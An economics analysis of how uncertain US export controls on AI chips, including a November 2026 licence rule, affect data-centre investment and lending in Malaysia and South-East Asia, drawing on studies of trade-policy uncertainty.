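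A 30% chance that the US government will bar new purchases next year but exempt existing sites lowers the value of waiting to 0.7 × 2.7 = $1.89 billion. Building now still earns $2 billion, so it becomes the better choice. But if the new rule would also destroy 60% of an existing site's value, building now costs the owner another 0.3 × 0.6 × 12 = $2.16 billion on average. Building now then loses $0.16 billion on average, so the developer should wait.

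| Next year's rule | Build now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access certain | $2.00bn | $2.70bn | Wait |
| 30% chance of a bar on purchases, existing sites exempt | $2.00bn | $1.89bn | Build now |
| 30% chance of a bar, existing sites lose 60% of their value | −$0.16bn | $1.89bn | Wait |

The risk of a bar is the same in the last two rows, so whether it speeds up or delays building depends on how the bar treats existing facilities. To speed up building, the exemption for those facilities has to be almost complete. At a 30% risk, building now is better only if the new rule would take less than about 3% of an existing site's value. The limit is low partly because an owner has $12 billion at stake, while a developer that waits can lose only the $2.7 billion it hoped to make. It is also low because the two choices are close in this example, but even if a bar were certain,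 the limit would be only 17%. If developers saw a 5% chance that a government imposing the bar would also break its promise and destroy 60% of the value of existing sites, they would gain almost nothing by building now.

### Policy that changes in jumps

Economists first worked out this incentive for taxes. In *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy* (1999), Kevin Hassett and Gilbert Metcalf studied the investment tax credit, which refunds part of the cost of new equipment. Governments tend to introduce a credit, leave it unchanged for some years and then abolish it. Hassett and Metcalf found that this kind of uncertainty brings investment forward, because companies use the credit while they can. If the credit instead drifted up and down in small random steps, more uncertainty would delay investment, much as in Pindyck's models.

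The hurdle formula for the $10 billion data centre also assumed sudden changes, but there developers had a reason to wait, because an adverse revision cuts the profits of companies that have already built. A company keeps a tax credit it has already claimed. Access to chips resembles a tax credit only if the government lets owners keep using the chips they have bought.

Companies may also delay investment if they expect a single decision to settle the policy. *Wait-and-see* (Stokey 2016) models a tax policy that will change only once. Companies stop investing until they know the outcome, then start the projects they had postponed, which causes a temporary boom. US chip policy has changed too often for developers to count on one final decision.

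The January 2026 rule on sales to China was a sudden change in Chinese buyers' favour, and they have two reasons to use it quickly. Washington may reverse it, and the chips they can apply for fall further behind the newest ones each year, because BIS limited the rule to the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

### Existing data centres under the November 2026 rule

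An operator in Johor without large Chinese customers can keep running the chips it has, so its situation is close to the one in the second row of the table. A Malaysian developer that guessed in 2025 that such a rule was coming had some reason to fill its building quickly.

The protection is incomplete because a building outlasts its chips. If the chips last five years and the building 15, then at 8% interest a little over half of the building's value comes after the first chips have worn out. An owner that could never get a licence for new chips would lose that share of the $3.0 billion to $4.2 billion spent on everything but Nvidia's equipment, or about $1.6 billion to $2.2 billion. That is 13% to 19% of a site worth $12 billion, far more than the 3% loss at which building early stops being profitable. The owner could sell to an American company, which needs no licence, but the sale would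 have to recover roughly four-fifths of the loss for building early to be profitable. So even this fairly mild treatment of existing sites may be too harsh to make firms build sooner.

Operators that serve large Chinese customers are nearer the third row, because they need a licence within 90 days to keep serving them. Buying chips early would not have protected these operators, and it would not protect one that takes on such customers later. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale. A company that buys a finished data centre in Johor would therefore face the same restriction.

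The rule may lead firms to buy chips sooner in countries it leaves off the list. BIS warns that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It may also temporarily bar exports to particular companies. A developer in the Philippines, a US ally not among the five listed countries, might reasonably fear that its country will be next. If it expects the same terms as Malaysia and can sell its building easily, it has a reason to order chips now. A Malaysian competitor, which already needs a licence, may do better to wait for BIS's first decisions.

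### Stockpiling

A company can also prepare for a restriction by stockpiling. Alessandria and colleagues found this pattern in US imports from China, which rose in the months before the low US tariffs on Chinese goods came up for yearly renewal and fell afterwards. The swing from peak to trough was 62% of the possible tariff increase, or about 19% for a product whose tariff could have risen by 30 percentage points. Yet importers seem to have put the chance of losing the low tariffs at only about 3.2% a year.

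An inventory model explains this. Each order has a fixed cost, so an importer lets its stock run down to a lower limit and then orders enough to reach an upper one. If prices may soon jump, it orders earlier and buys more, then draws on its stock for a while. Alessandria and colleagues found that imports swung more for goods that are easier to store. Imports may therefore hold up while a restriction is only a threat, then fall sharply even if it is never imposed. The cost of stockpiling also discourages new companies from entering the market.

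AI chips are expensive to store because they lose value even when unused. Suppose a developer's building will open in six months, and chips account for $6.5 billion of the project's $10 billion cost. Buying the chips now means paying six months' interest and wasting half a year of their useful life. At 8% interest, this costs about $0.5 billion if the chips lose 8% of their earning power a year, and about $1.3 billion if they lose 30%. But if the developer waits and the government bars purchases, it will have a $3.5 billion building and no chips to put in it. If nobody else wants the building, the developer could lose $5.5 billion, including the $2 billion profit it expected. Buying early is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a bar within those six months is above roughly 10% in the first case and 24% in the second. An importer of shoes or toys, which lose value more slowly, would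 stockpile against a much smaller risk.

Buyers also need enough time to stockpile. The Diffusion Rule gave buyers in middle-tier countries four months to get chips before their national ceilings were due to take effect, if Nvidia could deliver them, while the November 2026 rule gave buyers three days. Longer notice would have helped honest developers plan, but it would also have given smugglers and Chinese customers more time to stock up.

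### How fast do accelerators age?

The largest owners of servers disagree about how long their machines last. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the period over which it writes off some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. Chip performance has improved quickly. Nvidia's B200 reached customers a little over two years after the H100 and scores about 2.3 times as high on BIS's measure of processing performance.

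This progress is a reason to wait, because later buyers get more for their money. In the two-date example, the fall in cost from $10 billion to $9 billion represents one year of progress. If the cost fell to $8 billion instead, waiting would be worth $2.52 billion even with a 30% chance of a bar, and the developer would wait even though existing sites were exempt. If the cost did not fall at all, waiting would be worth only $1.8 billion even with certain access, and the developer would build now regardless of what it expected from Washington.

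Ageing also makes a later rule less of a threat to firms that have already built. In the hurdle example, chips and building together lost 8% of their earning power a year, and the owner received 28% of its discounted profits in the first two years. If the loss were 30% a year, that share would be 58%, so a rule arriving in the third year could do much less damage. With a 50% chance of a revision each year, the extra profit needed to make up for the unstable rule would fall from 15% to 9%. However, the project would have to earn far more in its first year because the owner would have less time to recover its money.

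A developer that expects fast progress and unstable rules might therefore wait for a new generation of chips and then buy immediately, because it would miss the chips' most profitable years if it delayed long after the launch.

### Long construction times

When a project takes years to build, waiting can also be costly, even if policy is stable, as *Investment Lags* (Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange, 1996) showed. A company that waits until it knows demand is high will open its plant years too late to profit, while one that started early will be ready. If demand turns out to be low, the company that started early can abandon the project and limit its loss. Greater uncertainty can therefore make an early start more attractive, because it raises the possible gains by more than the possible losses.

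Uncertainty makes firms build sooner only if construction takes a long time. In *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000) calculated when an electric utility should add capacity if it must pay for any shortage. Greater uncertainty led the utility to build later and on a larger scale when construction took one year, but slightly earlier and on a smaller scale when it took eight, and uncertainty had much less effect overall in the eight-year case. In *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, Maoz (2008) reworked the 1996 model and found that uncertainty always delayed investment when construction times were short. When they were long, increasing uncertainty sped up investment up to a point, then slowed it.

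A data centre that takes two years to build is closer to the one-year case, and its owner can wait until late in construction to order chips. The theory fits grid connections better where they take many years. A developer there may want to apply for power long before it knows what the chip rules will be.

Construction times also matter because US policy has changed faster than developers can build. A Malaysian developer might have shelved its plans when BIS published the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, then started a two-year project in May 2025, after the administration said it would not enforce the rule. It would finish in May 2027, six months after the new licence requirement. A competitor that started in January 2024 and kept building would have finished in January 2026, with ten months to fill the building with chips before the requirement.

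### Rivals for the same site

Competition can push developers in the same direction. Kulatilaka and Perotti (1998), in *Strategic Growth Options*, argue that an early investment may deter rivals or lead them to leave more of the market to the early investor, which then has more to gain if demand grows. It can sell more and charge more, so its profit grows faster than demand. For example, if profit is proportional to the square of demand, a steady demand of 3 gives a profit of 9, but an even chance of 1 or 5 gives an average of 13. Greater uncertainty therefore encourages investment when the advantage of moving first is strong. Their later paper, *Time-to-Market Capability as a Stackelberg Growth Option*, is more cautious, noting that the overall effect is often ambiguous because the option to wait is also valuable.

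The argument concerns uncertain demand, and it applies to chip rules only when moving early secures something that rivals cannot get later. The Diffusion Rule would have created that kind of advantage, because chips that one buyer imported under a national ceiling would have left fewer for the others. In Johor, land and power are now the scarce resources. A Malaysian developer that waits for a licence may lose a good site to an American company that doesn't need one. Rushing to build would be a poor response, since the developer might never get its chips, but reserving the land and the power connection could still be worthwhile.

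Campello and Kankanhalli explain why uncertainty can make a small first step of this kind more attractive. In their model, it encourages investment in projects that a company must start now or never but can abandon after the first stage. Reserving a site might, for example, be equally likely to lead to a gain of $3 billion or a loss of $3 billion. A developer that can abandon the project if it would lose money should pay up to $1.5 billion for the reservation, ignoring interest. If the gain and loss were $5 billion each, it should pay up to $2.5 billion. Campello and Kankanhalli apply this argument mainly to research and development, where the evidence is mixed. For fixed capital, such as buildings and machinery, they report general agreement that uncertainty leads companies to spend less.

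## How much did unstable trade policy reduce investment in other industries?

An unstable rule can delay a data centre or bring it forward, and only evidence can show which effect is stronger. Most of the evidence comes from tariffs. Governments have several times threatened an industry with higher tariffs, or ended such a threat, while hardly changing the tariffs themselves. Economists who compared companies' behaviour before and after these changes usually found that the companies exported, imported or invested less while the threat lasted. Estimates of the reduction vary widely, and most of them concern trade, not investment.

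### Measuring uncertainty

To measure uncertainty about a tariff, an economist would ideally know which rates each company thinks possible next year and how likely it thinks each one is. Companies don't publish this. In their review of the field, Handley and Limão point out that no market combines companies' beliefs about trade policy into a price, as the currency market does for exchange rates.

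Some researchers instead measure uncertainty by counting mentions of it. Caldara, Iacoviello and colleagues (2019), in *The economic effects of trade policy uncertainty*, searched seven newspapers back to 1960 for articles that mention both trade policy and uncertainty. They also searched transcripts of listed American companies' quarterly earnings calls with investors. In 2009, about 3% of companies in each industry mentioned uncertainty about trade policy. By the end of 2018, almost 30% of durable goods makers did.

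Word counts capture threats that a government never carries out, but they follow the news more closely than the threat itself. Handley and Limão note that the newspaper index rose when Congress passed the North American Free Trade Agreement and then subsided. That pattern does not show whether companies felt safer under the agreement. Companies also use words such as "risk" for bad things that have already happened, so a tariff increase can be counted as uncertainty about one. A similar index for chip rules would probably have jumped in March 2026, when the press reported the draft worldwide licensing rule, and fallen after the Commerce Department withdrew it, even though a German buyer might still have worried about the next draft.

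Caldara and colleagues built another index from the volatility of actual tariff rates. It has the opposite fault, because it rises only when tariffs change. Such an index would have missed the Diffusion Rule's national ceilings, which never took effect.

Other researchers compare policy regimes. They look for an event, such as a trade agreement, that changed either the probability of a new policy (γ in the hurdle formula) or the range of policies that might follow. Published tariff schedules show how much exporters of each product stood to lose in the worst case. For example, an exporter of socket wrenches to the United States pays no tariff if its country has a free-trade agreement there, 9% if the standard rate for World Trade Organization (WTO) members applies, and up to 45% if its country has lost normal trade relations.

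The table does not show how likely the manufacturer thinks that worst case is. Researchers infer the probability from what companies did, so the estimate will be wrong if companies feared something other than the tariff in the schedule. The method also works poorly for barriers other than tariffs, because governments rarely publish a fallback for them. Chip licences have no such schedule. The nearest equivalent is the Diffusion Rule, whose tiers at least show what one administration considered reasonable for each country.

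### Products with more to lose

A country's exports may jump after a trade agreement because of a boom, a cheaper currency or a reform at home. To separate these causes from the end of a threat, researchers compare products from the same country over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that affects all products equally. If the threat was holding exports back, exports of the products it would have hurt most should grow fastest once it ends.

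In the Handley–Limão model, the share of profit at risk is 1 − (τ_high/τ_now)^(−σ), where each τ is one plus a tariff rate and σ measures how strongly customers react to price. With σ = 4, a common assumption, the Mexican wrench maker would lose 29% of its American profit at the 9% tariff and 77% at 45%. This share is ℓ in the hurdle formula, calculated here from a tariff schedule instead of guessed.

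Researchers can then test whether the effect occurs because companies are holding back to wait. If so, the threat should matter only in industries where entering a foreign market requires spending that a company cannot recover.

The method measures differences between products, so it can miss a fall that affects all of them equally. If every developer in Malaysia reduced investment by the same amount, a comparison among them would show no effect. Handley and Limão also warn of the opposite error, since industries can differ widely while the total barely changes.

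### When a threat ended

In the paper that introduced their model, published in 2015, Handley and Limão tested it on Portugal. In 1985 Portuguese exporters already paid low tariffs in the European Community (EC) and in Spain, but these low rates were not permanent and may have broken world trade rules. Without them, the exporters would have faced average tariffs of 8% in the EC and 14% in Spain. Portugal and Spain joined the EC in 1986, which made the low tariffs secure.

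Before Portugal joined the European Community, fewer firms exported the products that would have been hurt more by losing trade preferences. By 1987 that pattern had disappeared. Before then, exporters had behaved as if there were about a one-in-three chance of losing the preferences. According to the model, the change in trade policy accounted for 61% of the growth in the number of exporting firms and 87% of the growth in export value. Lower tariffs alone produced only 20% and 30% of those predicted effects, and most of the rest came from greater certainty that tariffs would stay low.

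These shares are surprisingly large, and joining the EC changed much more than the tariffs Portuguese manufacturers faced. They also gained common product rules and better access to European finance. If those changes helped products with high threatened tariffs more than others, the model would overestimate the effect of removing the tariff threat.

The effect of uncertainty is easier to isolate in China's case because the tariffs it faced hardly changed. *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017) studied China's exports to the United States before and after it joined the WTO in December 2001. China had paid the standard US tariffs since 1980, but the House of Representatives voted on them every year in the 1990s and three times chose to withdraw them. In 2000 the standard tariffs averaged 4%. Without them China would have faced an average of 31%, which with σ = 4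 would have cost an exporter about 60% of its American profit. This is also the loss assumed for the $10 billion data centre.

After China joined the WTO and the yearly votes ended, its exports grew fastest in the products that had faced the largest threatened tariff increases. This pattern appeared only in industries with unrecoverable entry costs. Handley and Limão used other countries' sales to the United States to account for changes in American demand, and China's sales elsewhere to account for changes in Chinese supply. They estimate that ending the threat raised Chinese exports to the United States by 32 log points, or about 38%, which was about a third of the growth in log terms between 2000 and 2005. The comparison across products is persuasive evidence that ending the threat raised exports, but the estimate of the total effect comes from running their model with and without the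 threat, so it depends on the model's assumptions.

Handley and Limão estimated that exporters saw a probability of around 13% that they would lose the standard tariffs. The 3.2% a year that Alessandria and colleagues inferred from stockpiling is much lower, but they looked at when importers placed orders and left out the decision to enter the market at all. When they later included that decision and studied a longer period, they got 11%, according to the 2022 review. The effect on trade may therefore be easier to establish than how likely exporters thought they were to lose the standard tariffs.

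None of these estimates is zero, even though the United States never withdrew the standard tariffs from Chinese goods. A count of past changes would have put a Chinese exporter's risk at zero. German buyers have not faced an adverse change either, but German developers and their lenders may still take the possibility of one into account.

Exports are only a rough guide to investment, but the review describes two studies that looked at investment directly. Liu and Ma found that, after China joined the WTO, Chinese firms in the industries that had faced the greatest threat invested more and obtained more patents than other firms. Pierce and Schott found that American manufacturers in the same industries invested less in buildings and equipment. Some of the investment had therefore moved from one country to the other. The November 2026 rule could likewise push projects from Malaysia to Japan.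 Measuring its effect by comparing the two countries would count each of those projects twice, as a loss for Malaysia and a gain for Japan.

A smaller reform gives more direct evidence on the value of a long-lasting rule. In 2014 the European Union (EU) lengthened the interval between reviews of its reduced-tariff scheme for developing countries from three years to ten. Borchert and Di Ubaldo estimate that this change raised exports under the scheme by about 7%.

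### When a threat appeared

Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU allowed researchers to study a threat as it grew.

In *Brexit Uncertainty and Trade Disintegration*, Graziano, Handley and Limão (2020) inferred the probability of a vote to leave from the price of a contract on an online betting market. The contract paid $1 if a majority voted to leave, and its price averaged about 30 cents, which implies a chance of about 30%. For each month from August 2015 to June 2016, they combined the price with the share of profit that each product would lose if Britain and the EU charged each other the EU's standard tariffs. This estimate used only data from before the referendum result, so the subsequent fall in the pound could not distort it.

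When Britain became more likely to leave the EU, trade between the two fell most in products with high standard tariffs. Graziano and colleagues calculate that a lasting rise in the probability of leaving, like the one after the referendum, would reduce this trade by 10% to 18%, even though the average threatened tariff was only 4.5%. The range of goods traded narrowed mainly because fewer companies started exporting a product, rather than because more companies stopped. The effect appeared only in industries where companies could not recover the cost of entering the market. Companies did not respond to the risk of a trade war, which would have brought much higher tariffs, presumably because they thought one unlikely.

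This calculation extrapolates a long way, from eleven months of shifting odds to the effect of a permanent change. It also assumes that exporters' beliefs moved with those of bettors. When Graziano and colleagues corrected for the chance that exporters expected tariffs other than the EU's existing ones, their basic estimate grew by a factor of 1.8. Other researchers found smaller effects. Crowley and colleagues found that fewer British firms exported high-tariff products after the vote, but they found no effect on export values. In Steinberg's simulations, uncertainty had a negligible effect on trade. The evidence that Brexit risk discouraged companies from entering new markets is therefore stronger than the evidence that it cut total trade by a tenth or more.

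Caldara and colleagues measured actual investment by 1,482 American companies in farming, mining and manufacturing from 2015 to 2018, a period that includes the start of President Trump's first trade war. They compared companies that raised uncertainty about trade policy in their earnings calls with companies that did not. At first there was almost no difference, but after a year the companies that raised it had about 2% less capital (buildings and equipment) than the others.

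A 2% gap in capital can mean a large gap in investment. The average company in the sample increased its capital by about 0.8% a quarter, so 2% is roughly two-thirds of a year's growth. But few companies were worried enough to mention the subject, though the share that did rose from 2.8% in 2017 to 13.2% in 2018. Caldara and colleagues estimate that this increase reduced US business investment by about $23 billion, or 1%. Their statistical models of the whole economy, covering the period since 1960, gave a fall of 1% to 2% that lasted about a year.

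A manager whose business is doing badly may blame Washington, in which case low investment would be causing the worry about trade policy, rather than the reverse. Caldara and colleagues got similar results with and without controls for each company's prospects, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The effect was similar but less precise when they added service companies, which include data centre operators. Uncertainty had a significant effect on investment in 2018, but the share of each industry's costs subject to new tariffs did not. Benguria and colleagues found the same contrast among listed Chinese companies, according to the review.

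The American investment data end in mid-2019, when US tariffs had changed only modestly. The tariff changes of 2025 and 2026 were much larger, but a threat twice as large does not necessarily reduce investment twice as much, because a company that has already shelved a factory over a moderate risk cannot cut that investment again when the risk grows.

### Uncertain access to inputs

A data centre operator is more like an importer of parts than an exporter. It buys expensive foreign chips, designs its building around them and sells the computing power, often in another market. The closest study is *Firm Input Choice Under Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Handley, Limão and colleagues, 2020), which examined the foreign inputs that Chinese firms bought around the time China joined the WTO.

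China cut its own import tariffs during the 1990s, from an average of around 50% in 1992, but made no binding promise to keep them low until it joined the WTO. Before then, a Chinese factory that redesigned a product around a foreign component risked paying the old tariff again. Handley and colleagues measured this risk for each input by how much its price would rise if the old tariff came back. Before China joined, firms imported less of the riskier inputs. Afterwards this effect was much weaker, and firms became more likely to adopt inputs that had been risky. The promise to keep tariffs low increased imports of inputs by more than China's tariff cuts between 2000 and 2006 did.

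Firms also bought less of a component when other components they needed were at risk of higher tariffs, even if its own tariff was safe. This effect should be stronger for data centres, because a factory can often use a domestic part instead, but a substation and a cooling plant earn almost nothing without accelerators. Uncertain access to chips would then reduce orders for transformers and chillers too.

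Handley and colleagues had to assume that importers feared a return to the tariffs of 1992. If some expected a smaller increase, the true response to each percentage point of risk was larger than the estimate. The threat came from the importers' own government, which had to consider the harm to its own factories, whereas a Malaysian operator depends on officials in Washington, who have less reason to care about its losses.

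Chinese firms mostly responded by adopting fewer foreign inputs. But uncertainty does not always lead buyers to switch to domestic suppliers. According to the review, Charoenwong and colleagues studied American companies from 2003 to 2018 and found that the domestic share of their suppliers did not rise as trade policy uncertainty rose, and that it fell among companies that sold mostly abroad.

### From a tariff to a licence

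A tariff makes a purchase more expensive, while a licence requirement can delay or prevent it. The tariff studies are more useful for judging the effect of delays than of refusals, because a refused licence would do more damage than any ordinary tariff. The cost of a delay can be compared with that of a tariff. Suppose a developer has finished a $3.5 billion building and waits six months for a licence to import $6.5 billion of chips. At 8% interest, the idle building costs it $140 million, about as much as a 2% tariff on the chips. That is well within the range of tariffs that exporters were threatened with before Brexit.

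In the hurdle example, a 50% yearly chance of a revision raised the required profit of the $10 billion project as much as a permanent 24% tariff on the chips would. A developer that never got its chips would lose more than that example assumed.

The companies in these studies also had more alternatives. A Chinese toy maker shut out of the American market could still sell in Europe, and according to the review, British exporters of high-risk products moved some of their sales outside the EU after the referendum. A Malaysian operator that cannot buy from Nvidia gains little by turning to Nvidia's American competitors, because they must follow the same rules. The threat of losing access to chips should therefore harm an operator tied to Malaysia more than the threat of a tariff would. An international investor can build in another country, so the loss to Malaysia may be much larger than the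 loss to the world.

| Study | Threat | Outcome measured | Use for data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handley and Limão, Portugal | Loss of low European tariffs | Export entry and value | Direction only |
| Handley and Limão, China | Much higher US tariffs | Exports and prices | Direction only |
| Graziano and colleagues | Tariffs between Britain and the EU | Monthly trade | Direction only |
| Handley and colleagues | Return of China's old import tariffs | Purchases of foreign inputs | Direction; possibly a size for licence costs that resemble a price increase |
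| Caldara and colleagues | US trade policy in general | Companies' capital; US investment | A rough size for general worry, not for a refused licence |

We can't estimate the size of the effect from the export studies because the cost of entering a foreign market has little in common with the cost of a data centre. The input study could help if someone first expressed the delays, legal fees and reporting duties of a licence as a percentage of the chips' price, but its estimates would still come from factories that could choose among many components and suppliers. Caldara and colleagues' 2% is the only figure here that covers companies' buildings and equipment. It is a reasonable starting guess for a company worried about the rules but still able to buy chips, although most of the companies studied made products whose markets grew slowly.

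Spending on AI data centres has grown much faster, which changes the effect of unstable rules in a way the trade studies cannot measure. An unstable rule that raises the hurdle from $1.50 billion to $1.73 billion a year stops only the projects whose expected profit lies between those figures. When demand is strong, the developers of most projects may expect to earn $2 billion or more and will build anyway. If demand weakens and the expected profit on many projects drops to around $1.6 billion, the same rule could stop a large share of them. Handley and colleagues found a similar pattern among the least productive Chinese firms, which responded least to the risk because few of them were close to adopting new inputs anyway.

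Fast growth also makes a loss hard to see. If a country's data centre capacity would have grown by 50% in a year under a stable rule, ending the year with 2% less capacity would still mean growth of 47%. An unstable rule could therefore discourage some developers even during record construction in Johor, and counting the data centres that open there does not reveal how many more would have been built under a stable rule.

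## Have allies and partners delayed data centres?

Within three weeks of the November 2026 rule, lenders had slowed, questioned or withdrawn from at least six large loans for data centres in Asia. At least four of the borrowers serve Chinese technology companies, which the rule targets directly, so these delays are stronger evidence of that rule's effect than of the effect of four years of changing policy. Before November 2026, investment in South-East Asia had grown quickly despite earlier changes to the rules.

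Investment figures can mislead because developers count data centres at different stages. After a government approves a project, the developer may take years to build it or may drop it. Developers sign contracts for electricity before they build and can leave most of the chips until last. A figure of 500 megawatts may therefore refer to either a reserved grid connection or a building full of running machines.

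### Malaysia

Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data centre and cloud investment across 86 projects in the first nine months of 2026, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). That was 35% of all the investment it approved. The period ended seven weeks before the new rule took effect, so this boom occurred under earlier rules, which had already changed twice for Malaysian buyers.

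Much of Malaysia's planned data-centre capacity has not been built. Johari Ghani, the trade minister, put the combined maximum demand of the country's 117 data centres at about 23,500 megawatts. By Jensen Huang's figures, land, buildings, power and cooling for that much capacity would cost at least $350 billion, excluding chips. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), so most of the 23,500 megawatts must be electricity that operators have reserved for later.

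A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that operators sign up early for large amounts of power to fix the price, since the profit from having it may exceed the penalty for not using it. Some of that capacity would probably have stayed unbuilt whatever the export rules were.

The same man, who is based in Shanghai and spoke anonymously, claimed that up to half of South-East Asia's signed future capacity "may not happen" because of the November rule. He probably based this estimate on the power contracts he described, in which operators may reserve half the capacity for Chinese clients. If so, it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because operators would lose all of that capacity only if they were refused nearly every licence and then failed to find other customers.

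*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) gives a better-documented estimate of the Chinese share. Garcia Herrero is an economist at the French bank Natixis, which has a financial interest because it has lent to data centres in the region. From known owners and tenants, she estimates that 32% of working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. For Malaysia and Thailand alone, it is above 45%. These figures measure how much capacity the rule could affect, though some Chinese tenants may get licences.

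Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Malaysia, told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective". He added that projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers might struggle to find money. As a property consultant, Tan has an interest in reassuring investors, so his admission of a "sudden chill" is more credible than his view that capital has stayed.

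The Malaysian government did not contest the rule, and Johari said on 18 November that operators should comply with it. The government soon faced a second American measure, this one against a single group of companies, Singapore-based Megaspeed. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-East Asia. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it diverted chips to China, which the company denies.

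On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist. One of them, Speedmatrix, had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). Malaysia's trade ministry then had data centre operators told not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven companies.

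The Megaspeed case makes it harder to tell why investors became cautious. The new rule came eight days after the press revealed a relationship between Huang and Megaspeed's founder, and four days after Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive. A bank that reviewed its data centre clients in late November may have been worried about the next rule or about smugglers among those clients.

### The stalled loans

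Bank loans pay for much of the construction in South-East Asia. Garcia Herrero reports that cloud companies built only 16% of the region's data centres for themselves, compared with 48% of capacity in the United States. The rest of the region's data centres belong to companies that rent out space and borrow heavily to build it. A nervous lender can therefore stop a project that the developer still wants to build.

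Bloomberg reported in late November that banks had held up billions of dollars in loans linked to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and to Alibaba and Tencent (republished in Spanish by El Financiero as *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?*, 2026). Bloomberg put the total for four loans at $7.8 billion, and no deal had been reported cancelled, according to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026). A private credit fund withdrew from a loan in Thailand, according to *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. Reuters described two more loans, in Indonesia and South Korea, in *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (AsiaOne, 2026).

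| Borrower | Amount | Known Chinese customer | Reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, for sites in Malaysia | $6.6bn | ByteDance | Some lenders holding off while they investigate |
| Zankore, Indonesia | Up to $3.1bn | None named | Signed in September; nothing drawn |
| PaleBlueDot, for a site in South Korea | About $600m | Xiaohongshu | Lenders asking whether it needs a licence |
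| Aolani, Singapore | $480m | ByteDance | Several banks reassessing |
| Digital Halo, for a site in Malaysia | $372m | Alibaba | One bank has declined |
| Unnamed data centre, Thailand | $300m | None named | One fund has withdrawn |

The six loans total about $11.5 billion. By comparison, borrowers across Asia and the Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centres from January to 2 December 2026, according to Reuters. Not all of the $11.5 billion would be new money, because Bridge was trying to more than double an existing loan, as the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *贝恩资本旗下Bridge Data Centres据悉拟将贷款规模扩大至66亿美元* reported in October. Up to $3.3 billion of Bridge's loan could be existing debt, which leaves at least $8 billion of new money in doubt.

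Zankore's loan best illustrates how an unstable rule can cause delay. Zankore is a neocloud, a company that buys accelerators and rents them out. Nokia, Nvidia and an Indonesian telecoms company are developing it, and Zankore signed the loan two months before the rule. The lenders are now asking whether it can legally import and use the chips. They are also weighing the chance that the United States will delay, refuse or later withdraw a licence. They would worry about withdrawal even if Zankore already had its licence.

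PaleBlueDot's loan shows that the rule also affects allies it does not list. The company is headquartered in California and the site is in South Korea, so the licence requirement for the five countries does not apply. But the intended customer, Xiaohongshu, is a Chinese social media company, and supplying it with enough computing power requires a licence in any country. Whether this deal needs one may depend on how Xiaohongshu uses the machines, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems.

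Faisal reports that more than a dozen bankers told Bloomberg their teams were waiting to learn how the rule would affect borrowers. Loan bankers in Singapore expected six- to twelve-month delays in financing for accelerators in the region. For the $10 billion data centre with a hurdle of $1.73 billion, such a delay would cost roughly $115 million to $230 million. Bernanke's reason for waiting applies here, since lenders should learn a good deal from BIS's first licence decisions about which borrowers can operate.

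Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase tightened the terms of Bridge's loan before the rule existed and before the news about Huang broke on 8 November. According to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026), the new wording makes Bridge responsible for following US chip rules and could let the banks declare a default if it breaks them. The banks may have expected tighter rules, but Bridge had also sold computing capacity to Megaspeed, which was reason enough for a stricter contract.

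On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, Dina reported that about a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders had told Bloomberg their firms had not changed their terms. A week later, Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks were asking data centre clients to say who was using the clients' chips, according to CFi.CN's *AI芯片管制收紧 银行严审数据中心最终用户* (2026). The bankers' answers therefore probably came too early to show much about the rule's effect.

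### Is the cause the rule, the tenants or the credit market?

Credit was available in September. ByteDance asked banks for $20 billion, received orders for more than $30 billion and borrowed $29.6 billion at a lower price, according to *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026). But a company as large as ByteDance can borrow when a small neocloud cannot, and *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (The Star, 2026) described Malaysia's data centre industry as "already facing questions over financing and returns". The rule may have stalled some loans that were already in trouble.

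Who rents the machines seems to matter more than where they are. OCBC, a Singaporean bank, said that most of its data centre business served large American cloud companies and that it had found no major compliance problems. If credit had tightened for everyone, lenders to data centres serving those companies would probably be worried too. Electricity shortages and long waits for chips can slow construction for years, but neither suddenly got worse in mid-November, so they do not explain why several loans stalled at once.

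On this evidence, the most likely cause of the delays is the expected loss of Chinese tenants, followed by doubt about whether non-American operators will get licences. The evidence is weaker for fear of another revision, though analysts at the rating agency S&P think it matters. According to Faisal, they wrote on 24 November that operators and lenders would probably stay cautious about new projects even if the United States reversed the rule the next day.

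Lenders can respond to that fear without refusing to lend. Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, told Reuters that lenders may require a borrower to show its US licence before it draws money for chips. A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development* describes contracts that set out in advance how operators and tenants will divide the costs of a regulatory change. Settling who bears the loss lets a project proceed. Purush points out that the loss can be large, since an operator may lose its main customer and still owe money for reserved power, construction work and interest.

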